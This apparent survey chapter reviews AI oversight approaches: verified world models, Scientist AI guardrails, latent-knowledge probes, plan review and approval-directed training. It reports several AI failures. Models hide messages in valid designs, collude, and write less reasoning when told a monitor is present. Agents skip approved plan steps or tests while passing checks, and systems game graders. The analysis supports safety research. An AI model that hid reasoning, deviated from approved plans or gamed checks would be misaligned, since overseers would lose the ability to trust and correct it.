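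### Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which davidad wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, turned the idea into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how a system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification within the world model. People mainly supervise the world model and the specification. They don't need to trust whoever finds the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

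In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), davidad said that the world model would supply assumptions for proofs, and that picturing it as a giant simulator, as people often do, is a misunderstanding. Kolly and Segerie compared it to a very realistic video game. Nobody could use the model to forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it could support a proof that, say, three hurricanes at once have a probability below 1 percent. The proof could be far too long for anyone to read and could rely on neural networks, provided that a checker could bound their errors. For example, a network might propose a solution to an equation for airflow, and the checker would measure how far that solution was from satisfying the equation.

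The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to build these tools, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. In its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA later cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that davidad expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of work on physical infrastructure in favour of cybersecurity. The infrastructure work was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service, but ARIA concluded that companies were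 making high-risk AI openly available regardless.

Nora Ammann, who replaced davidad as programme director, acknowledges in the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and, later, control systems for things like power grids. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory teams as finished and others as active, with cybersecurity funding still open. In mid-2026, davidad, now the programme's technical adviser, told Cognitive Revolution that he expected useful world-modelling tools in late 2027, when the programme ends. The work on world models was still almost entirely theory at the time of the interview.

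Engineers would no longer have to prove that the large AI system itself is safe. They would keep it in a sealed environment and release only products, such as a program or a small single-purpose neural network, that come with proofs. A dangerous system might still hide a message in a valid design. To prevent this, davidad would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until the system can prove that only one answer is best. The system could then give only that answer or none.

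According to Ammann's thesis, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Auditing is a more realistic job for people than approving every step of a proof, but an overlooked assumption can undermine everything that depends on it.

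### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal does without a fully readable model but still separates describing the world from acting in it. His non-profit LawZero, founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

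The first stage labels the training data. If an engineer wrote in May that a server was idle, the label records that the engineer wrote this, with the date and source. "The server is idle" is a separate hypothesis, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. The labels are meant to stop the predictor from repeating what people say when asked what is true.

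The predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the data and some starting assumptions. It can answer directly, or first generate intermediate statements and evaluate each one, as a mathematician might sketch a proof before deciding whether to believe a theorem. People can read those statements along with the answer. Developers never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. This removes one source of the incentive to please a grader, which Højmark and colleagues found growing in o3.

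A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the odds of harm with and without a particular answer from the system or action by another AI. Suppose a deletion would raise the chance of a serious outage from 0.1 to 1 percent. The odds rise about tenfold, a difference of 2.3 in natural log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the deletion and one with a threshold of 3 would allow it. People choose the threshold and the harms to check.

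The safety argument is that, to cause a disaster on purpose, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound assumes that dangerous predictors are rare before training and that training doesn't favour them.

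In practice, the predictor's errors may not be independent, since one gap in the data could make it underestimate many related harms. The theorem does not address this, because it measures danger by what the data support rather than by what is true. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from the argument, and they specify what the labelling stage must achieve but do not give a finished method for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a promotional article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

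### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network that predicts well must contain a lot of information about the world, even if no one can read it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report of that name. In their example, an AI system operates the doors and defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, although the system may have predicted the theft in order to predict the picture.

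People could train a second component, a reporter, to read the network's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates the network's internal state accurately would do just as well as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people would give the wrong training label. More examples of the same kind therefore don't help, and a mistaken label would reward the reporter that imitates people.

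The cloud company could have the same problem if its dashboard showed a green tick next to every backup even when the files were empty. If people always judged backups by the dashboard, a reporter could get a perfect score by learning to report what the dashboard shows. Bengio's separation between claims and facts is meant to avoid this failure during training, but someone still has to make sure that the system uses "the backup exists" to refer to the backup and not the tick.

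### Imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation, which Christiano proposed in 2020 and Beth Barnes explained in a 2021 essay, gives people the job of judging hypotheses and gives machines the job of searching for them and making predictions. A machine proposes a written hypothesis about the world. People, or a model trained to imitate them, estimate how plausible it is and what it implies about cases where the outcome is known. The machine looks for the hypothesis with the highest value of

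log P(hypothesis) + Σ log P(outcome | case, hypothesis).

The first term measures how plausible people find the hypothesis, and the second adds up how well they predict the known outcomes when they use it. People then apply the best-scoring hypothesis to new cases, and a machine learns to imitate their answers at scale.

For example, one hypothesis might be that nobody needs a server that has been idle for 30 days, and another that some idle servers do periodic jobs. Managers give the first a 60 percent probability and the second 40 percent. Under the first hypothesis, there is a 5 percent chance that staff will miss a server after it is switched off, and under the second a 30 percent chance. If staff missed three of the last ten switched-off servers, the second hypothesis becomes about 17 times as likely as the first. The managers initially favored the wrong hypothesis, but they could understand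 the better one once they saw it.

An ordinary network might learn the shortcut "idle means unneeded" without anyone noticing until the end of a quarter. With this approach, the shortcut has to appear as a claim that a person can reject. But a hypothesis detailed enough to match a large network's predictions might fill a library. People would then need AI help to judge it, and a hypothesis they find plausible could still be wrong in the parts they didn't examine.

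### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

Researchers have had some success in reading beliefs with probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern that behaves like truth, without using any correct answers. They turned each question into two opposite statements and trained a probe to assign the two statements probabilities that add up to one, penalizing it when both were near a half. The probe was 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, averaged over six models and ten sets of questions.

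Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many other patterns pass the same test. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added rather than what was true. A probe could just as easily learn what some character in the text believes, which brings back the problem of the reporter that imitates people.

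Probes trained with known answers have done better. Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes only on prompts without it. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, so the models apparently still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. It recovered 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

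Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes for deception on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. A probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses in their tests when the threshold was set so that 1 percent of ordinary chat responses caused a false alarm. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless actions a day would set off about 100 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

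In all these experiments, the researchers knew the truth and could check the probe's answers. The vault example covers cases where nobody knows the truth. The results make it more likely that networks contain usable beliefs, and adding a probe as an extra warning takes little work. But good scores on known answers can't show that a probe will keep tracking the truth once people are fooled. In davidad's judgement, building an understandable model is much more plausible than eliciting knowledge from a network trained end to end.

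### How much of a useful model people can understand

The main reason to think people can understand an accurate model is that good scientific theories tend to be simple. Engineering designs are more complicated. A modern processor, for example, has billions of components. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, davidad therefore proposed that people check the science and use machine-checked proofs to verify the complicated designs. He thinks that existing science covers the scale at which human infrastructure operates, and that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists with AI help could audit a formal version of that science.

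A commenter on the original proposal asked whether people should instead find ways to trust AI systems without vetting every change to a world model. Davidad replied that he would prefer to trust AI systems as virtuous agents but feared that nobody would learn to build them in time. He also argued that his plan avoids the usual problem that people can't fully understand a useful network. In his plan, a checker works with the entire policy network, including the parts that nobody can interpret. People review the world model before it has any large effect, and they can discard the parts they don't understand. He considers this human review feasible for world models but not for policies, because people can't explain the best way to play even a simple game like Go.

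The reply deals with the size of the network but not with everything people might discard. If the discarded part contained a warning that no scientist could follow, the readable model would be less safe as well as less accurate. Reviewers also have to understand the model's language. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood her main series of texts on it. Better software could hide much of the mathematics, as a spreadsheet hides its code, but then reviewers would have to trust the software.

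The appeal to simple theories is also weaker for the cloud company. Its world model must hold thousands of local facts, such as which server closes the accounts, that can't be derived from physical laws and that change whenever someone starts a project. If the model has 2,000 entries for servers, disks and databases and 5 percent of them change each week, a person who spends three minutes on each change needs five hours a week. At $100 an hour, that costs about $2,200 a month, which the company can afford out of the $10,000 it saves. A world model of a national economy would need far more reviewers.

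### Dangers outside the model

A proof protects people only from dangers that the model can represent. Kolly and Segerie think the model could leave out advanced physics and start at the level of quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the checks would avoid risky experiments. The model would still have to connect many scales, from molecules to buildings, and something would have to determine when the extra detail matters. For example, a robot needs a model of chemistry in a laboratory where an experiment could explode, but not in an empty room. Kolly and Segerie also say it's unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would need to include.

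Computer security shows how hard it is to supervise a system's model of the world. Suppose a company wants a guarantee that a screen always shows which programs are running. An agent could use an undiscovered software flaw to change what the screen shows. The model can't include flaws that nobody has found, so either engineers must verify all the relevant hardware and software, or the model must treat every unfamiliar operation as a possible attack. The second option is safer, but it would block a lot of the agent's ordinary work.

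Ranges of probability help with dangers that people can name but can't quantify, though not, as Kolly and Segerie note, with dangers that nobody has thought of. Searching for surprising predictions should reveal some of these, and different groups of reviewers will notice different omissions. But nobody can measure how many remain, so a proven risk of 1 percent means 1 percent plus the unknown chance that the model omits something important.

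### From a proof to the world

Davidad now agrees with Russell that people can plausibly make good enough models of the world, especially if the models include ranges for what people don't know. He says he used to object to formal guarantees, as critics often do, because mathematics can establish facts about a model but not about the world. On his current view, a proof establishes that a disaster is unlikely if the science is right. Engineers already rely on conditional guarantees like this when they calculate the load on a bridge.

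There is practical evidence that verification can work for software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann cites this as proof of principle. She notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of a system, but she expects AI to change that. In her thesis, she also calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs, which could reveal a false assumption before it causes harm.

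Physical systems are harder. A critic who replied to Kolly and Segerie found it implausible that anyone could use the plan to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which the critic considered close to the minimum for such AI to be useful. The critic wanted the researchers to test the doubtful steps early with small prototypes. In 2026, davidad told Cognitive Revolution that verification could show that a factory's robots make protective masks and not drones, a narrower claim that someone could check without proving every consequence of the factory's existence. Nobody in the programme has yet demonstrated even this narrower version, so the critic's request for prototypes still seems reasonable.

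### The cost compared with end-to-end training

End-to-end training adjusts one network to produce good results and lets it form whatever internal model works best. Developers don't have to translate knowledge into a formal language, wait for reviewers or discard what people can't understand. Kolly and Segerie estimated in 2023 that carrying out the full Open Agency Architecture would require major AI companies to stop developing larger models for at least a year. They reported that davidad expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider and that their critic thought this very unlikely. They also noted that MuZero, the plan's example of an effective separate world model, did badly at Stratego, a game with hidden information.

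Such a pause requires coordination, and davidad himself has abandoned that part of the plan. He told Cognitive Revolution that China's effort to make its own advanced chips had removed the incentive for rivals to slow down together. Even with unlimited time, the safest version would do only part of the work people want from AI. He estimates that tasks worth 5 to 12 percent of GDP could have specifications precise enough to allow a single best answer. The rest would need a weaker guarantee or another form of supervision.

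This approach compares better with end-to-end systems on work that organisations won't currently give to AI without a person checking each step. A verified controller for a power grid may cost more to develop than an end-to-end one, but an operator can't use the cheaper controller if a regulator rejects it. AI progress also makes verification cheaper, because stronger AI systems write formal models and proofs faster. Scientist AI avoids part of the development cost because it can act as a guardrail on a company's existing agent instead of replacing it. The company still has to run an extra prediction before each risky action, and false alarms will block some useful actions.

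The cloud company could benefit from modeling only part of the world. It could keep a checked list of which servers, files and jobs depend on each other, and require proof before each deletion that a second copy will remain and no listed dependency will break. An ordinary agent trained end to end could do everything else. The company would pay for human review only where a false belief could lead the agent to destroy something, but somebody would still have to remember to list the server that closes the accounts.

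## Reviewing plans before they are carried out

A plan is a proposal for reaching a goal, and it exists before the system has had any effect on the world. The manager's goal, a bill one fifth lower, leaves open which servers and files the cloud agent should touch, and many plans could meet it. A single action, such as a delete command, takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. Someone who reads a plan can object to a particular step while changing it costs only a few minutes. Suppose the agent proposes the following:

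1. Delete files older than a year from the main disks.
2. Copy files older than a year to cheaper storage.
3. Delete disk snapshots older than 30 days.
4. Shut down idle servers.
5. Remove unused database tables.

A careful engineer would notice that steps 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. Anyone who knows that the snapshots are the company's backups would question step 3. Steps 4 and 5 would destroy the most, even though they look harmless.

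Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, drafts a plan and waits for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests, which suggests that they take plan reviews fairly seriously. An approval protects the company only if the plan contains the decisions that matter and the agent then follows it. The reviewer must also be able to work out what the plan would do, often using the agent's stated reasons, which may not be its real ones.

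### The open agency model

Drexler proposed in 2023 to divide planning and execution among several roles. Writers on AI risk often imagine a single agent that forms its plans internally, where nobody can read them. In Drexler's proposal, generative models receive the goal as a prompt and produce a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use the criticism to choose one. Separate agents then carry out the steps in small increments, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitors report results so that people can revise the plan.

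To reduce the cloud bill, one model might suggest moving old files, another merging databases, and a third committing to a year's rental in return for a discount. If the manager chooses the discount, the agent that arranges it does not need delete permissions.

Drexler expects the model to suit work that calls for many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car or playing a board game. The main benefit for supervision is that one system has to write a plan clearly enough for another to carry it out, so people can read the plan and reject it if it is poorly explained.

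The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that dividing the work either loses the intelligence that makes advanced AI useful or concentrates it in one part, which then contains the whole alignment problem. For example, a planner that can invent a new drug might have its own aims and write plans that serve them.

Drexler replied that a very capable system can fill any role in the model, since no part needs to have limited intelligence. His argument for safety is that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that developers can arrange quite naturally. How reliably the critics catch flaws depends largely on how independent they are. If each of three critics misses a flaw 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure stays at 20 percent.

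Davidad finds Drexler's case against collusion convincing but thinks that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large number of systems. He expects that if there are only two unconstrained systems, collusion will become almost certain as they grow more capable. He accepts that the part of his own architecture that searches for a policy will hold most of the intelligence, and he relies on the specifications and the proof checker to keep that part on target. Soares regards such plans as avoiding the central problem, and Davidad doesn't dispute this because he means his plan as a stopgap.

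His reply depends on a checker, which most plans don't have. The manager who reads the cloud plan has only their own judgement and the critics' comments. Whether Soares's objection holds for ordinary plan review therefore depends on how much readers can tell from the plan of a system that may know more than they do.

### What a plan leaves out

In a plan to "shut down idle servers", the important decision is how to define "idle". The agent used thirty days of logs, which can miss a server needed only at the end of each quarter. Naming that server in the plan would help only a reviewer who knew what it did. "Remove unused database tables" has the same weakness, and if a reviewer approves it, the agent could delete the company's customer records. Reviewing the plan also can't catch a mistyped disk name, because that mistake happens when the plan is carried out.

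*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports similar gaps, described by ten software practitioners. One had seen a plan that relied on a connection blocked by a network rule, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only in a colleague's head. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request but paid less attention to whether its proposal would work.

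The plans that developers have published are mostly practical documents. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plan files, which dealt mainly with implementation steps, file locations and tests. Over three quarters of the files came from one project, so they may not be typical.

Felder and colleagues built a tool, also called Waypoint, that makes an agent list its assumptions separately from its steps. For each assumption, the agent must state whether it saw evidence in the code, relied on a named outside source, intends to test the point later, or is merely asserting it. It also lists what it could not inspect. In this format, the cloud plan would contain the assumption that nobody needs a certain server, the thirty days of logs as evidence, and a note that the agent had not seen older logs. An engineer who read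 that would have an obvious reason to ask whether anyone needs the server at the end of the quarter.

### Whether the agent follows the plan

In most agents, an approved plan is only text the model can consult, and no software enforces it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. One model usually followed all four steps in order but added its own, while the others often skipped reproducing the bug.

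All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none. Leaving a useful phase out of the plan led to worse results than having no plan, and some sensible additions also made results worse. For instance, when the plan told agents to run the existing tests first, one model spent too much effort on the test setup and fixed fewer bugs. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved results.

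*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting a run as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though it could take extra actions in between. Depending on the model and type of task, 12 to 68 percent of runs passed. Agents followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, a model kept to 66 percent of its shortest plans but only 5 percent of those with more than ten steps. Some of these departures were probably harmless, and the three models tested were not among the strongest available.

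The same researchers then used separate software to control the order of the work. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on fixing software bugs. Following the plan more closely doesn't explain all of the gain, because the best method for the household tasks also tried several plans and kept the most promising run. The cloud agent could not do that with real deletions.

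Stronger models also depart from plans that people have approved. Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to review plans for two new features in a bookmark manager, one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents, running Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, then implemented all 32 plans without supervision. They met 31 of the 33 requirements that reviewers had added to the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 added to the others.

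Most failures in ordinary plan mode were tests or checks that the agent never carried out. In one case, the developer had asked for a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the module, connected only one place to it and edited the rest individually. Another agent stopped before building the web and mobile parts of its plan, yet its work passed every test of the requested behaviour. Waypoint requires evidence for each criterion that the agent can check, which may explain its better record, but the two sets of requirements were also of different kinds.

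*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gathered agent failures from users' reports. Of these failures, 11.5 percent were deviations from an expected course, such as an agreed plan, and 1.8 percent were bad plans.

A company can close part of the gap by turning the approved plan into limits that a machine enforces, as Zhu and Cai propose for loose instructions. The cloud agent could then delete only the disks listed in the plan.

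### Whether the stated plan reflects the system's reasoning

A reviewer often relies on a plan's stated reasons as well as its steps, but those may not be the reasons the system proposed it. The closest evidence comes from research on chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. Researchers call this text faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. In a review of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. One study it describes found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the study tested only whether models said they had followed a hint about the answer the user wanted.

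*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". Readable reasoning has since become less dependable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, write it in readable language, and write what it actually computes. A monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would by watching actions alone.

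All three leading developers have reported problems monitoring recent models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but better aligned. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. The system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* explains that merely telling Astra a monitor is present can make it write disproportionately less. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible, with no spontaneous attempts to obscure its reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models.

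*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models rely more on their written steps, independent of post-training. The findings are compatible, since a model can rely on every step it writes and still leave something out, or write nothing when a task is easy for it. Written reasoning also remains useful in practice. OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the system had been running.

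These studies concern working notes. A plan is probably a weaker guide to a system's reasoning than those notes, because the system writes it for someone who will approve or reject it. Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

Plan review can still work when a plan doesn't fully reflect the agent's reasoning, if software restricts the agent to the approved steps. An agent that wanted to delete the backups for a hidden reason would still have to list the deletion in its plan, and the engineer could refuse. The protection is much weaker for a step like "remove unused database tables", because the agent decides later which tables count as unused.

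### Whether readers can foresee the consequences

Experts struggle to predict from a proposal how well an idea will work. In a study of research ideas, expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Other researchers then carried out both kinds of project, changing only about three experimental details in each. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points between proposal and execution, while that of the human ideas fell by 0.63. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) attributes much of the difference to what reviewers considered. Without results to examine, they often assumed a method would work and rarely discussed the details of the experiments.

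*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 members of the public. Each worked with an AI assistant on six simulated tasks. The assistant's plans were flawed for three of them (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant's actions one by one, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

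| User's part in the work | Participants | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 3.8 | 54% |
| Correcting actions | 64 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Editing plans | 61 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Editing plans and correcting actions | 60 | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in overall success were not statistically significant, but editing made all three correct plans worse on average. The alarm plan worsened most. Its quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could edit plans but not correct actions, and the share of correct results fell from 95 to 75 percent. Editing helped with the currency task, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the assistant always missed one of them. But only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could split the step had both transactions completed.

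Most participants had not noticed the flaws. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome. The assistant could also fail when the plan was good. For the trip to Japan, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only 6 percent of unsupervised runs succeeded. When users could correct the assistant's actions, 23 percent succeeded.

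The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The results are more informative about people, who trusted plans that looked tidy and sometimes made good ones worse.

The study by Felder and colleagues is the closest later test, though it did not repeat the experiment. It used current models and professional or student developers, and its results complicate the case for reviewing plans. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, and so did 16 runs in which the agent had no plan. Reviewers still contributed things that the task had not specified. One asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining, and the agent built it.

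With Waypoint, reviewers made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in ordinary plan mode, and 15 corrections to the software's behaviour, compared with 7. They also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so their extra confidence may not have come from better understanding. In the earlier interviews, six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line.

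That habit is reasonable for code that a developer can discard, but the cloud company can't recover a deleted disk by inspecting the result. It also has time for a slower review. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes in Waypoint and 8 minutes in ordinary plan mode, including the time the agent needed for revisions. If reviewing the cloud plan took an engineer three hours a month, it would cost the company $300, far less than approving every command. For another $300, someone from the accounts department could read the plan too, and would be far more likely than the engineer to recognise the server used to close the books.

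## Rewarding actions in training by foresight or by results

A trainer's feedback affects every later run of the cloud agent, while a manager who rejects one of its plans changes only that run. In process supervision, the trainer judges each step. If the agent deletes a company's only backup during training, the trainer can penalize the deletion immediately, but this relies on foreseeing the harm. In outcome supervision, a trainer who scores only the final bill will reward the same deletion because it saves money, so this method relies on the score covering everything that matters.

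### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed building agents entirely around foresight. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if other moves are more likely to win.

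An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur can decide no better than the less able of them. Christiano thinks this limit is less restrictive than it seems. The ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, without Hugh having to do that thinking. Arthur can also use these predictions for smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore before choosing a chess move. A program that made billions of these decisions, each as carefully as Hugh would, could play much better than Hugh.

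Christiano also expects such an agent to fail gently. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people would correct it. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and people would soon notice. Hugh also doesn't need to write rules for unforeseen situations, because Arthur will do whatever Hugh would approve of. But Hugh's approval doesn't prevent harm that appears only over many actions. The research leader whose email agent kept turning her students away would have approved each refusal.

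The ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 to driving across when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating for driving is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur waits.

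### Learning good actions or learning goals

Many researchers would rather have machines learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine watches what people do and infers what they value. These researchers argue that a goal is simpler to learn than the right action for every situation. There is also plenty of evidence about what people want and what causes what, whereas feedback on individual decisions takes a lot of work to collect.

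Christiano replies in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that an agent seeking approval can infer people's goals too. The cloud agent could notice which files engineers protect, work out that they value backups, and predict that they would disapprove of a deletion. It would need only enough direct feedback to confirm that its overseers usually approve of actions that lead to what they want.

Developers could then train the agent to pursue the inferred goal, but Christiano sees an advantage in still training it to seek approval. Any inferred goal is an approximation, and an agent that pursues it will act on the errors in it. An agent that seeks approval can depart from the inferred goal when it expects people to object. This is only useful if the agent can predict objections that the inferred goal doesn't account for, and it has to learn people's goals and their likely objections from much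 the same evidence.

### Objections to relying on approval

An agent may need goals of its own to predict approval well. For instance, it might plan how to gather more information about Hugh. Christiano suggests that Arthur could make its internal decisions by approval too, and run a calculation only if Hugh would approve of running it. But Arthur can't consult a prediction of Hugh before moving each number in its memory, so some steps must run without this check. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build such an intelligent agent without introducing internal goals. Modern training makes such goals a more pressing concern because it selects whatever internal process scores well, and the o3 experiments suggest that one such process is an effort to please the grader.

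The agent might also exploit its rater's mistakes. Christiano answers that Arthur considers only the rating of its present action, so it has no reason to influence Hugh's later judgements. He adds that an agent whose internal decisions also followed Hugh's approval would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that rating one action at a time doesn't remove the problem, because people rate an action by imagining where it leads. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcast host Filan (2025) described Ngo's example of an AI system writing a book. The rater reads the first paragraph, imagines the book will sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will turn out to be propaganda for AI.

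Lindner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that a system that already planned this way could earn high approval. But he thinks training is unlikely to produce one, because the early steps of a manipulative scheme usually look strange and so earn less approval than ordinary work. He and Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when raters can foresee an action's impressive result but not the bad means used to reach it. Raters would reject the scheme if they also foresaw the means, and would have no reason to reward it if they foresaw neither.

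Finally, an agent that needs approval can't use ideas its rater would never accept. Christiano would have each overseer work with another approval-directed agent so that together they can judge the agent in training. The improved agent would then help judge its successor. Lindner points out that judging is often easier than inventing. He regularly recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would not have thought of it. But people don't always judge well. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants trusted the flawed plans they were shown.

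### Process and outcome supervision

In 2022, Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, placed AI systems on a spectrum from process to outcome supervision. Systems trained end to end are at the outcome end. One example is MuZero, whose world model need not describe anything a person would recognise. At the process end, people trust the result because each step makes sense. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, without having seen many similar telescopes succeed.

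Most systems fall somewhere between rewarding actions by foresight and rewarding them by results. A company could train an AI adviser purely on business returns, or train it to copy decisions that a well-informed manager would endorse beforehand. As a middle option, the manager could narrow the choices to several that look equally good, and a statistical model could pick the one with the best predicted returns.

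Ought preferred process supervision for two reasons. First, many important tasks have no outcome that a trainer can use. For example, nobody can wait 30 years to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Second, when training does use an outcome measure, a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. Ought conceded that developers would feel strong pressure to supervise outcomes instead, because they can almost always improve a given score by training all the components together. After that, the components no longer have separate roles that people can check.

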